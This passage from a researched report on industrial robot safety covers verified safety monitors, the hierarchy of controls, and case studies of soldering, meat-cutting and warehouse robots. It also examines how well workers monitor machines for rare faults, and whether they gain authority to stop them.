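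A mathematical proof has the same limit. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a safety monitor written in the proof checker Lean. The monitor uses distance, speed, force and emergency signals to decide whether the robot should continue, slow down or stop. The proofs guarantee that the monitor never lets the robot continue when its rules forbid doing so, but they do not cover the sensors or the choice of safe distances. If a sensor reports that the nearest person is two metres away when a hand is ten centimetres from the gripper, the monitor follows its rules and tells the robot to continue.

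### What the four methods leave over

Even when the sensors work and the settings are right, some hazards remain:

- Sharp, hot or pointed tools can injure someone at forces that would be harmless from a padded arm. The new edition of the standard has much more detail on grippers and other tools for this reason.
- The robot can drop or throw its load, and the load can have edges that the arm does not.
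- Pinch points form wherever the arm comes close to a bench, a rack or its own joints.
- A robot that has stopped for a person may start again by itself when its sensors no longer detect anyone.
- Workers or managers may bypass a sensor that stops production too often.

The forklift in Washington State restarted unexpectedly and killed a man. The 2025 standard now defines a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped machine still until somebody resets it. Collaborative applications appeal to employers partly because they avoid the interruption of a reset, which creates commercial pressure to let the robot resume by itself.

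Similar pressure leads workers to bypass safeguards. A new annex to ISO 10218-2 gives advice on loading stations that workers will not be tempted to bypass, but following it is not required. Workers are likely to tape over a sensor that trips ten times an hour for no visible reason, and whoever does so will probably be named in an accident report as the cause.

None of the four methods helps when the robot isn't moving, as in the Ohio claims where it had no power.

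### When the worker becomes the safeguard

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best option is to remove the hazard, and the last is to give people protective gear. The steps differ in how much they need from the worker:

| Step | Example at a robot | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Pallet wrapping that does not shed strips, so nobody has to clear the sensors | Nothing |
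| Substitute something safer | A blunt gripper instead of a sharp one | Nothing |
| Engineering controls | A scanner that stops the arm, or a force limit | Stay where the scanner can detect them and leave it switched on |
| Warnings | Lights, alarms, floor markings | Notice the signal and react in time |
| Procedures and training | Pressing the emergency stop before clearing a jam | Remember the rule and have time to follow it |
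| Protective gear | Cut-resistant gloves | Wear it every time |

Measures high in the hierarchy of controls protect even a tired or distracted worker, while lower ones, such as warnings and training, fail when the worker's attention does. An employer that relies on warnings and training has made the worker part of the safety system, whether or not the job description mentions it. Workers often become de facto safety monitors because of decisions an integrator made long before they arrived.

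It isn't always obvious which step a measure belongs to. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) propose a risk assessment for mobile robots on construction sites and sort protective measures into three groups. The group for prevention at the source includes both reducing the robot's speed and force and having a site supervisor watch how workers move. Unlike a reduction in speed or force, supervision protects workers only while the supervisor is paying attention.

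A collaborative robot's risk score depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. The last factor is reasonable in principle, because a slow machine in an open space is easier to dodge than a fast one in a corner. But an assessor who assumes workers will jump aside is relying on their alertness to lower the score, and may then decide that a better guard isn't needed.

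Sometimes only the lower steps of the hierarchy of controls are available. Technicians often need the power on to find a fault, and they cannot lock out an arm they have to watch move. Training and a slow manual mode are sensible protection in that case. Relying on them for a jam that happens every day is harder to justify, because a jam that frequent is worth designing out.

### A soldering robot without a fence

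Kim and colleagues, who all work for Neuromeka, tested the company's two-armed robot on a working production line for electric motors at its factory in Pohang, South Korea. One arm picked up motors and inserted cables, while the other carried a soldering iron. With no fence around it, the robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes of running time.

A laser scanner at the corner of the workstation scanned for people, and a neural network estimated which parts of the space they occupied. If something entered the stop zone over the work area, the robot stopped. If something entered only the slow-down zone, which extended 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, the robot ran at 70 percent of its normal speed. A light showed red, yellow or green. When the worker left, the robot resumed by itself. The researchers call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

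The monitor was designed to avoid unnecessary stops. The researchers estimated that it added 9 percent to production time, compared with 23 percent for a conventional system that stops whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table. Their safety analysis does not report how often the monitor missed people.

The settings suggest that a hand alone might be a borderline case. The robot stopped when more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone appeared occupied. By the paper's dimensions, the zone is about 1.1 cubic metres, so the threshold is roughly 1.1 litres, or nine of the five-centimetre cubes into which the software divides the space. A flat hand lined up with the cubes fills about eight. A forearm would normally enter with the hand and push the count over the threshold, but the scanner might detect less of someone reaching in behind a motor or a cable holder.

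The researchers also calculated how hard the robot would hit someone in the slow-down zone. The more energetic arm had 0.295 joules, below their limits for the hand (0.49), the arms and the chest, but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). They consider contact with the face unlikely because the robot works 90 to 120 centimetres above the floor, below most people's heads. But a worker who bends down to look at a solder joint or pick up a dropped cable brings their face to that height. The 2025 standard calls for a specific assessment of contact with the head and face. The researchers note that slowing the robot to 43 percent of normal speed would meet the face limit.

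This calculation assumes that the monitor has already detected the person and slowed the robot. If it has not, the arm may be moving at full speed with about 0.60 joules of energy, which is above the limit for the hand as well. The arm also has a built-in collision stop, but the limits are for blunt contact, and one of the two arms holds a hot soldering iron.

Before the trial, one person ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered the cables by hand and tested the finished motors. The robot took over the soldering. The worker still loaded motors and cables, and removed and inspected finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. During these inspections, the worker found two badly inserted cables, which took about 47 seconds each to repair.

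The robot paused three times because something went wrong. Once, solder jammed in the feeder and took about five minutes to clear. The other two times, the worker had forgotten to load cables, and the system had no way to check for them. The researchers later added automatic checks for eight kinds of fault. In tests, the checks caught nearly all missing or wrong cables but only 78 percent of soldering failures, so a person still has to inspect the motors.

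Dipping and testing used to take 156 seconds per motor. The researchers expect the new arrangement to produce a motor every 160 to 176 seconds. Unless the dipping machine can run unattended, that leaves the worker 4 to 20 seconds per motor for loading, unloading and repairs. A worker with so little slack has a reason to hurry when the solder feeder jams. Five hours is far too short to find out how often hurrying would lead to a burn or a collision.

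### A robot with a carving knife

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they felt they had to watch a meat-cutting robot. The Virginia Tech researchers mounted an electric carving knife on a commercial robot arm and had it slice pork loins into chops and trim the fat. Ten experts in meat processing and ten in robotics attended the demonstrations.

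In one demonstration, the robot stopped only if a person pressed an emergency button. In another, it stopped automatically if an overhead camera detected a hand near the knife or a force sensor detected that the blade had hit something hard. After each demonstration, the experts rated statements such as "I felt that I had to monitor the robot" on a scale from 1 to 7. They felt less need to monitor the automatic version, and 17 of the 20 preferred it to the button.

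The comparison is biased towards the automatic system. The researchers describe the manual button as standard industry practice, but safety standards treat an emergency stop as a backup to guards, scanners or other safeguards. An experienced plant manager would not normally let people work beside a robot holding a knife with only a button to protect them. The experts' general concern about safety also fell after the demonstrations, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.052).

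Feeling less need to watch the robot helps workers only if its automatic stop is reliable. The researchers removed the robot's knife and tested the hand detector ten times with each of five people. It missed the hand in 3 of 50 trials, which is 94 percent accuracy, though the paper reports 96 percent. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 percent. At 6 percent, a worker who reached in 100 times in a shift would go undetected about six times.

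When the camera did detect a hand, the robot stopped about a hundredth of a second later. This does not include the time the camera took to detect the hand.

The force sensor would be a poor backup for the camera. It distinguishes meat from hard objects such as bone or the table, so it would not detect a finger until the blade reached the bone. In 20 trials with artificial bones, the sensor detected every contact, but the robot took 2.1 seconds on average to stop, and more than 4 seconds in three trials. Stopping the arm did not switch off the knife, and the researchers suggest adding this in future.

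The system also gives the worker new tasks. A screen shows the planned cut, and the worker approves it or drags the line to a better place. After each cut the robot compares photographs to measure how far the meat has moved, because a knife that hits bone tends to drag the meat along. If the meat has moved too far, a red light signals the worker to inspect it. Parekh and colleagues designed the lights because they did not think a factory could expect somebody to watch every cut.

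The better the automatic stop seems to work, the less closely people will watch the knife, and the less prepared they will be when the stop occasionally fails.

### Robots that drive or walk

Mobile robots come under different standards. In the United States, ANSI/RIA R15.08, first published in December 2020, covers industrial mobile robots, including vehicles on fixed routes and robots that find their own way around obstacles. An older standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, covers driverless industrial vehicles. Belzile and colleagues found that no standard they reviewed was both specific to mobile robots and applicable across different kinds of workplace, so they wrote their own method for construction sites.

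Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes mobile platforms in its definition of an industrial robot, but they also list applications with mobile platforms among the exclusions from Part 1. An integrator who mounts a robot arm on a mobile platform may therefore have to combine several standards.

ISO 10218 excludes settings where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025), and Part 1 also excludes service robots that interact with the public. The airport's cleaning robots and Seoul's delivery robots would fall outside the standard for both reasons.

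Companies often shut warehouse robots down while a worker clears a fallen package, which is safe but slow. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained robots to steer around people at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. They used a mathematical method that rules out movements leading to a collision.

The guarantee depends on accurate information about where people are and how the robot moves. The training data came from two people walking around and recorded each person only as a point on the floor. A worker who kneels with an arm stretched out to pick up a burst bottle extends well beyond that point. The researchers keep the robots at least 0.7 metres away, which allows for some of this extra space.

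Legged and humanoid robots raise a problem that the four methods do not solve. An ordinary arm can stop and lock its brakes, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. The safety distance would have to include the length of the fall. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, the 1.2 metres in the worked example would become about 2.9 metres. An emergency stop could also endanger a person who presses it while standing next to the robot.

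In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Until employers have rules for these machines that have been tested, the cautious choice is to keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, which usually means reinstalling safety fences.

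## How reliably can a worker spot a robot's rare faults?

If a scanner misses a hand or a gate lock wears out, the remaining protection is often a person who notices in time. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, mostly with radar operators, pilots and students, and rarely with people who work beside robots. People are poor at monitoring for long, uneventful periods but do better when the work keeps them involved.

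### The tasks that automation leaves over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the control of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. But the designers can't work out how to automate everything, so they leave operators the remaining tasks, often with little thought about how to support them.

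The operator of an automatic system has to check that it is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't. Automation makes both tasks harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new operating level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who used to run the plant by hand but now only watches it may have become a novice again. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process when the operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

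Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they only heard in a classroom. Some people in Bainbridge's day worried that automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The soldering robot in Pohang could lead to the same problem. The worker there used to solder the cables, but a successor might have to judge solder joints without ever having made one.

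Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Later researchers call the lack of this knowledge a loss of *situation awareness*, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* lists it among the problems that arise when people move from manual work to supervision. The airport's cleaners had a mild form of this problem because they had to guess where the robots were.

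An employer installs an automatic system partly because it does the job better than a person, but a person then has to judge whether the system is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Nobody standing beside a robot can check its distance calculations as it moves, so workers can only judge whether its movements look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in training. She also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Her argument therefore applies less well to the many workplace robots that fail often enough that people get good at handling the usual jams. It applies best to rare faults that look like normal operation, such as the faulty gate lock at the Michigan press.

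### How attention declines

During World War II, British airborne radar observers missed more signs of German submarines the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His participants watched a pointer move like a clock hand and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Academies book. In later experiments, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes.

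Bainbridge concluded from this research that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A 10 percent decline is less severe than that, but it adds to the signals that people miss even when they are fresh, and it happened in people who had nothing else to do.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on two main explanations. People may lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, or they may adopt a stricter *criterion*, requiring more evidence before they report a signal. A review in the 1970s found that a stricter criterion explained at least part of the decline in nearly every case, and often all of it. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the vast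 majority. Other researchers have since challenged that result, partly because people who look away or daydream for a while can produce similar data.

A worker who misses a fault because they no longer see it needs a break, while one who sees something odd and lets it pass may need to know that they won't get into trouble for a mistaken stop. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the number of missed faults alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers also need a reliable count of false alarms, and that many common experiments produce too few false alarms to provide one.

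People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this *low-prevalence effect* in baggage screening and in mammography, where 3 to 5 of every 1,000 screened cases are cancers. Dangerous robot faults can be much rarer than these cancers.

### Complacency beside a reliable machine

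Workers near robots usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how other work affects monitoring. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

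The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference.

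*Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do for a picker working against a timer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices, so experience isn't a reliable defence. It also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

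Operators also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure when a system fails only once in 10 million hours, as *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes. The safety controls of most industrial robots may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, someone who spent 2,000 hours a year beside one robot would wait about 500 years on average for a failure, so experience can't teach them to look out for one. The safety driver of the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 also had the job of watching for rare failures.

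In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits and also looked around the display less. A worker watching a robot may wait days for a serious fault, and the experiment doesn't show whether reactions keep slowing over waits that long.

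### Experiments with robots

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked in red. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

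The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2, so the first group missed about twice as many (1.7 against 0.8). Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. A supervisor watching them would probably have seen nothing wrong. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem with making operators keep a log to stay alert, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

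The students' check was still useful, though weaker than they believed. The robot alone found 95 percent of the defects, and if the students left its correct marks in place, the two together found about 98 percent.

People react more visibly to a robot that is making something for them. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with some errors programmed in and others unplanned. The 49 people who used it reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, most often by smiling, talking, leaning in or helping the robot.

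Participants first reacted visibly an average of 18.8 seconds after the error could have been noticed, with wide variation. That is soon enough to save a cup of coffee but too late to avoid a moving arm, which can reach a person in less than a second. To prevent such collisions, a camera paused the robot when a hand came near. Participants also lost interest with repetition, and three of the seven who came back several times began to look at their phones or walk away while the robot worked.

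These were members of the public, and a barista responsible for the machine might watch it differently. Stiber and colleagues cite field observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers often ran into errors daily and had to work out the fixes themselves.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 participants did a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly. Their trust fell less when the robot kept failing in the same way than when its failures varied. People may therefore go on trusting a robot that jams in the same way every day. That is reasonable for the jam, but it could make them less wary of a fault they have never seen, though trust ratings can't show whether it does.

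### Why most stops look like mistakes

Suppose a robot has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 cycles. The worker beside it catches 90 percent of the faults, and wrongly suspects a fault in 1 percent of the sound cycles. The figures are invented, but they describe a very good observer. Over 100,000 cycles, the results are:

| | Faulty cycles | Sound cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker stops the robot | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
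| Worker lets it run | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 stops, or about 8 percent, are justified. The other 999 look like lost production. Most stops are false because there are 999 times as many sound cycles as faulty ones, even though the worker is wrong about only 1 percent of the sound ones.

In general, the share of justified stops is:

share = fault rate × detection rate / (fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-suspicion rate)

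With the same worker, this share depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

| Faulty cycles | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A more reliable robot therefore makes the same worker's judgment look worse. The soldering robot in Pohang, with two badly inserted cables in 108 motors, was in the upper half of the table, and most stops would be justified at that fault rate.

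If a cycle takes 30 seconds, 1,000 cycles fill a shift of a little over eight hours. The worker stops the robot about 11 times in that shift. At two minutes per stop, the robot loses 22 minutes, 20 of them to false alarms. A supervisor who sees only the log of stops has reason to complain, and after ten false alarms the worker has reason to ignore the next suspicion.

The worker may then start to demand more evidence before stopping the robot. If they cut their false stops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent of sound cycles without getting better at seeing faults, their detection rate would drop from 90 to about 70 percent under the standard model of signal detection, which assumes two bell curves of equal width. They would stop the robot fewer than two times a shift, and the lost time would fall to about three minutes. Over 250 shifts, missed faults would rise from 25 to 75. Management would see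 the production gain immediately, but would probably not learn about the extra misses until one caused damage or an injury.

Whether the original 11 stops were excessive depends on the fault. They used about 24 minutes of production time for each fault caught. That is too much if the fault is a dropped milk jug, but well worth it if the robot might start moving while someone is reaching into it. The share of justified stops is therefore a bad measure of a worker's judgment unless it accounts for the consequences of missing a fault.

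No experiment has measured these rates for people working beside robots. But some users of the coffee robot mistook three of its normal actions for errors, including its tight grip on the cups. Someone who worked with it every day would presumably learn that the grip was normal, which would reduce needless stops.

### What people notice that sensors miss

Laboratory participants have had minutes or hours of practice, while workers may have years. Cymek and colleagues point out that robotic inspection systems sometimes miss very fine cracks, or mistake dust or oil for a crack, and that people can often tell the difference. Workers also learn how a machine usually behaves, as the security guard in Seoul did with the delivery robots.

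People can both notice and diagnose faults. One user of the coffee robot suspected that it had not pressed hard enough to puncture a capsule. Groups volunteered information about 96 percent of the errors they saw, compared with 15 percent for people on their own, partly because group members talked the problem through. But some users who stepped in did the wrong thing and caused another error, which they then blamed on the robot.

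Practice can make people's monitoring performance less likely to decline over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people trained for several hundred trials, until they could detect the signal with little effort. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session.

Physical involvement also helps. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wearing a robotic grasping aid recovered from most of its errors and did not drop significantly more objects than before, although they trusted it less. A worker standing next to a robot has less information, however, because they don't handle the object directly.

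These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that other tasks make people worse monitors. Bainbridge's account suggests how to reconcile them. Manual operators notice odd behaviour in whatever their job requires them to look at, but may be as bad as anyone else at noticing changes elsewhere. Being busy therefore helps if the work brings signs of the fault into view, and otherwise it takes attention away. For example, a recycling sorter who picks up what the arm has missed sees its mistakes while working, but a cleaner mopping another part of the terminal doesn't see a stalled robot.

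### When people monitor well

How reliably a worker spots a fault depends heavily on the signal it gives. Over a long watch, people detect sounds more reliably than sights, and they do better still when the same signal reaches both eye and ear. Detection also improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control.

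A robot can also warn the worker of a possible fault, as the meat-cutting robot does with its red light. An adjustable setting determines how much a small movement of the meat counts toward triggering the light. A more sensitive setting flags more bad cuts but also sends the worker to inspect more good ones, the same trade-off the worker faced in the example. Parekh and colleagues did not test whether the light helped anyone find faults.

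Giving workers more information about a robot can also hinder them. In *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 34 people played a game modelled on warehouse picking while wearing a headset that displayed a mobile robot's position, plans and condition. The display made them more efficient only when software turned it transparent wherever it covered a real object or label. The study measured task speed, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a malfunction sooner.

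Breaks and feedback reduce the decline in attention, according to Klein and Feltmate. In one early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break or even a telephone call helped, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Safety posters and reminders at morning briefings are therefore unlikely to improve monitoring.

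Training with frequent faults also helps, because people who practise when signals are common detect more of them after they become rare. Airport baggage scanners use a related method, inserting fake images of weapons among the real scans. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, but warned against making the machine fail more often because operators would stop trusting it. Clearly announced drills would probably avoid most of that problem.

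A second inspector can catch what the first one misses. Two inspectors who each find 70 percent of defects would together find 91 percent if they worked completely independently (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). In practice, inspectors often do not work independently. Cymek ran two experiments in which people searched simulated mammograms, with about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs in each. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

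Having a second person watch at the same time seems to add little. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than one person did. Two workers near the same robot may each assume the other is watching it, so an employer who wants a second check probably has to make it a separate task.

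## Do workers gain authority along with the responsibility?

A worker who notices a fault can prevent an accident only if they are able to act on it. Many engineers and robot makers expect automation to make this easier. They predict that robots will take over hauling and repetitive tasks while people move up to judgment, supervision and repair. Workers would direct the machines through simple interfaces and learn skills that lead to better jobs.

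Parts of the optimists' case are plausible. A warehouse picker without robots or conveyors may pull a cart weighing hundreds of pounds, and few people would miss doing that. Scott, the airport cleaner who asked for training, wanted the kind of repair work the optimists promise.

Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, dispute five common arguments for automation, including the claim that it will create new and better jobs. They agree that robots suit highly toxic or dangerous work such as clearing mines. But they argue that many jobs are dull or dirty only because of exploitative conditions, and that supposedly autonomous robots often need people "scuttling around after them" to fix breakdowns. They set out to make a pro-labour case, so their review doesn't weigh the evidence neutrally.

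If the optimists are right, people who work with robots should report more say over their work than people who do the same job without them.

### A survey of 16 warehouses

In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) made this comparison at an American online retailer he calls Sigma. Its fulfilment centres handle the same products under the same procedures but move orders in one of three ways. In cart centres, pickers pull boxes around by hand and choose their own pace and route. In conveyor centres, belts carry the boxes to pickers who each stay in one zone. Robot centres usually have both goods-to-person robots and mobile robots that carry goods through the aisles alongside a picker.

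Kowalski surveyed hourly workers in 16 centres in 2022 and 2023 and analysed 1,506 responses. Between 52 and 58 percent of workers responded, depending on the technology. The centres had no union, and he did not survey the temporary workers, who made up a tenth of the workforce.

*Decision authority* is a standard measure in job surveys of how much control workers have over how they do their work. Kowalski measured it by how strongly workers agreed that they could make many decisions themselves and that they had "a lot of say" over what happened in their work. He converted all his measures to a scale from 0 to 1, then adjusted for differences in department, pay, length of service, full-time status, age, gender and ethnicity.

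The table shows how far robot and conveyor centres differed from cart centres. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Robot centres | Conveyor centres |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | −0.066 | −0.068 |
| Variety and learning | −0.059 | −0.064 |
| Support from supervisors | −0.035* | −0.034* |
| Support from coworkers | −0.048 | −0.034* |
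| Job security | −0.069 | −0.067* |
| Plans to look for another job | +0.080 | +0.055* |
| Job satisfaction | −0.062 | −0.064 |

Workers at robot centres reported less say over their work than workers at cart centres, and about as much as workers beside a conveyor. The 0.066 difference between robot and cart centres is about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Individual answers typically varied by about 0.9 points, so many people at robot centres reported more say than the average cart worker. The difference is modest, but it is the opposite of what optimists expect.

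Workers at robot centres were no more likely than cart workers to say they had energy left after work, even though robots did the hauling. This finding rests on a single question, so it's weak evidence about physical strain.

Productivity targets can't explain the lower decision authority, because they did not differ significantly between the three kinds of centre. Kowalski attributes it to the robots, which choose the route, guide the flow of work and keep workers in areas that colleagues can't enter. The measures were generally worse for people using goods-to-person robots, who stand in a small station, than for people using mobile robots, but decision authority did not differ significantly between the two groups.

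A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks for the other methods. This is convenient for new workers, but an hour can't cover much about what to do when a robot fails.

### What the comparison can show

Kowalski surveyed the centres once, after Sigma had installed the robots, so he could not see what the same jobs were like before. If Sigma had put robots in centres where the work was already worse, he would have found the same differences even if the robots had no effect.

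He found little sign of this. Centres with robots did not differ significantly in size from the others, and managers gave varied reasons why their building had a particular technology. Only 34 percent of the respondents at robot centres had worked there before the robots came, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The best evidence that robots reduce workers' decision authority comes from comparing people within the same building. At robot centres, pickers and shelf stockers, who use the robots directly, reported less decision authority than colleagues in other departments, but there was no such difference at cart centres. A strict manager or a bad location would affect everyone in a building, so neither would easily produce this pattern.

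Some of the other results are less certain. In the unadjusted averages, workers at robot centres felt slightly better supported and slightly more satisfied than cart workers, and were equally likely to plan to leave. Robot centres do worse on these measures only after Kowalski adjusts for other factors, including when he surveyed each centre and whether it took part in a separate experiment with problem-solving committees. These adjustments rely on only ten centres, five of each type. The finding of lower decision authority is firmer because it also appears in the unadjusted averages (3.26 out of 5 at robot centres and 3.47 at cart centres).

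Decision authority is also different from stop authority. Sigma's pickers start and stop the robots as part of their normal routine but still report having little say. A worker with no choice of route or pace might still have a firm right to halt a machine that looks dangerous, and a cart picker who plans their own route may have no power over a nearby conveyor or forklift. Kowalski didn't ask whether workers could stop a machine when they thought they should, or what happened if they did.

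### Who gets the better jobs?

The optimists could reply that robots improve the jobs of the people who maintain and supervise them, even if they make pickers' jobs worse. Kowalski's data can be used for a rough test. Compared with pickers who had similar pay and length of service, support staff at Sigma scored 0.068 higher on decision authority and 0.116 higher on variety and learning. He doesn't list what support staff do, but his sample includes maintenance workers, who probably belong to this group.

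Few workers have these better jobs. Support staff made up about 16 percent of respondents at robot centres and 13 percent at cart centres. If robots moved 3 in every 100 workers from picking to support, average decision authority would rise by about 0.002 (0.03 × 0.068), less than a thirtieth of the gap in decision authority between robot and cart centres. Kowalski does not report which workers got the support jobs.

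*The role of robotization in work design* (Berkers, Rispens and Le Blanc, 2023) examines how robots changed the jobs of order pickers and packers in eight logistics warehouses. All eight had automated whatever the technology could do efficiently, which sometimes left people with jobs made up of "left-over tasks". Only two involved employees in introducing the robots and treated the quality of the work as important. In some of the others, jobs still became less demanding or gave people a chance to learn new skills.

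Eight warehouses are too few to show how common such gains are, and a worker can gain skills without gaining authority. Berkers and colleagues warn that employers who ignore the quality of work risk making jobs simpler, more intense and less autonomous. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Will there be any meaningful work left?* describes the same project and notes that employees often have to make a meaningful job out of the tasks that can't be automated. Exception handling is typically one of those tasks.

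Unions or works councils might improve the outcome by giving workers a say before the robots arrive. Kowalski's survey can't test this because all of Sigma's centres were non-union and senior managers decided where to put the robots. He notes that the United States and many other advanced economies do not formally require employers to involve workers in such decisions.

There is better evidence on how a unionized workplace can handle workers stopping production. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) describes a California car plant, run jointly by General Motors and Toyota, whose production system depended on workers being willing to interrupt it. The plant had only a few robots, so this evidence is about authority over machines in general.

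### The cord that stops the line

Toyota gives assembly workers a cord to pull or a button to press when they notice a problem. This signal lights a numbered lamp on a large board to call the supervisor, according to the company's description quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The line keeps moving until it reaches the next fixed position, then stops. At NUMMI, the worker and the team leader had 60 seconds to solve the problem before the line stopped.

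*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reports that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes does not give the number of workers or vehicles at either plant, so the number of pulls per worker or per vehicle is unknown. But even if Georgetown were ten times the size of the Ford plant, its workers would have pulled the cord 100 times as often relative to its size.

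Most of those pulls cannot have stopped production for long. If a plant ran one line for 80 hours a week and each of 2,000 pulls stopped it for a minute, the line would be stopped for 33 of those hours. Toyota's workers can pull the cord so often because a pull is mainly a request for help.

In the earlier example, the robot lost 22 minutes a shift to the watching worker's stops, most of them mistaken. If a colleague could settle nine out of ten of the worker's suspicions while the robot kept running, the lost time would fall to about two minutes a shift. The worker could then report every doubt without much effect on production.

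A cord that takes up to a minute to stop the line is fast enough for a badly fitted seatbelt, but not for a robot arm moving towards someone's head. It can't replace an emergency-stop button, which halts a machine at once, although someone usually has to reset the machine afterwards.

In the fatal forklift accident in Washington State, a colleague pressed the emergency stop once a man was visibly trapped. It is harder to decide to stop a machine when nothing seems wrong, such as before clearing a strip of plastic. The fieldwork on robots doesn't report how often workers press emergency stops as a precaution.

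### Why did Ford's workers leave the cord alone?

Schifferes blames generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who has written about Toyota's management, gave a fuller explanation to the consultant Mark Graban, who included it in his Lean Blog post *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened. It also created team leaders who had no production tasks and could respond when somebody pulled the cord.

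Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the role unless its value was demonstrated. The role later disappeared. Liker thinks Dearborn's approach would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it. His account is second-hand, but it explains how a working cord could become useless, since pulling it only causes a delay if no help comes.

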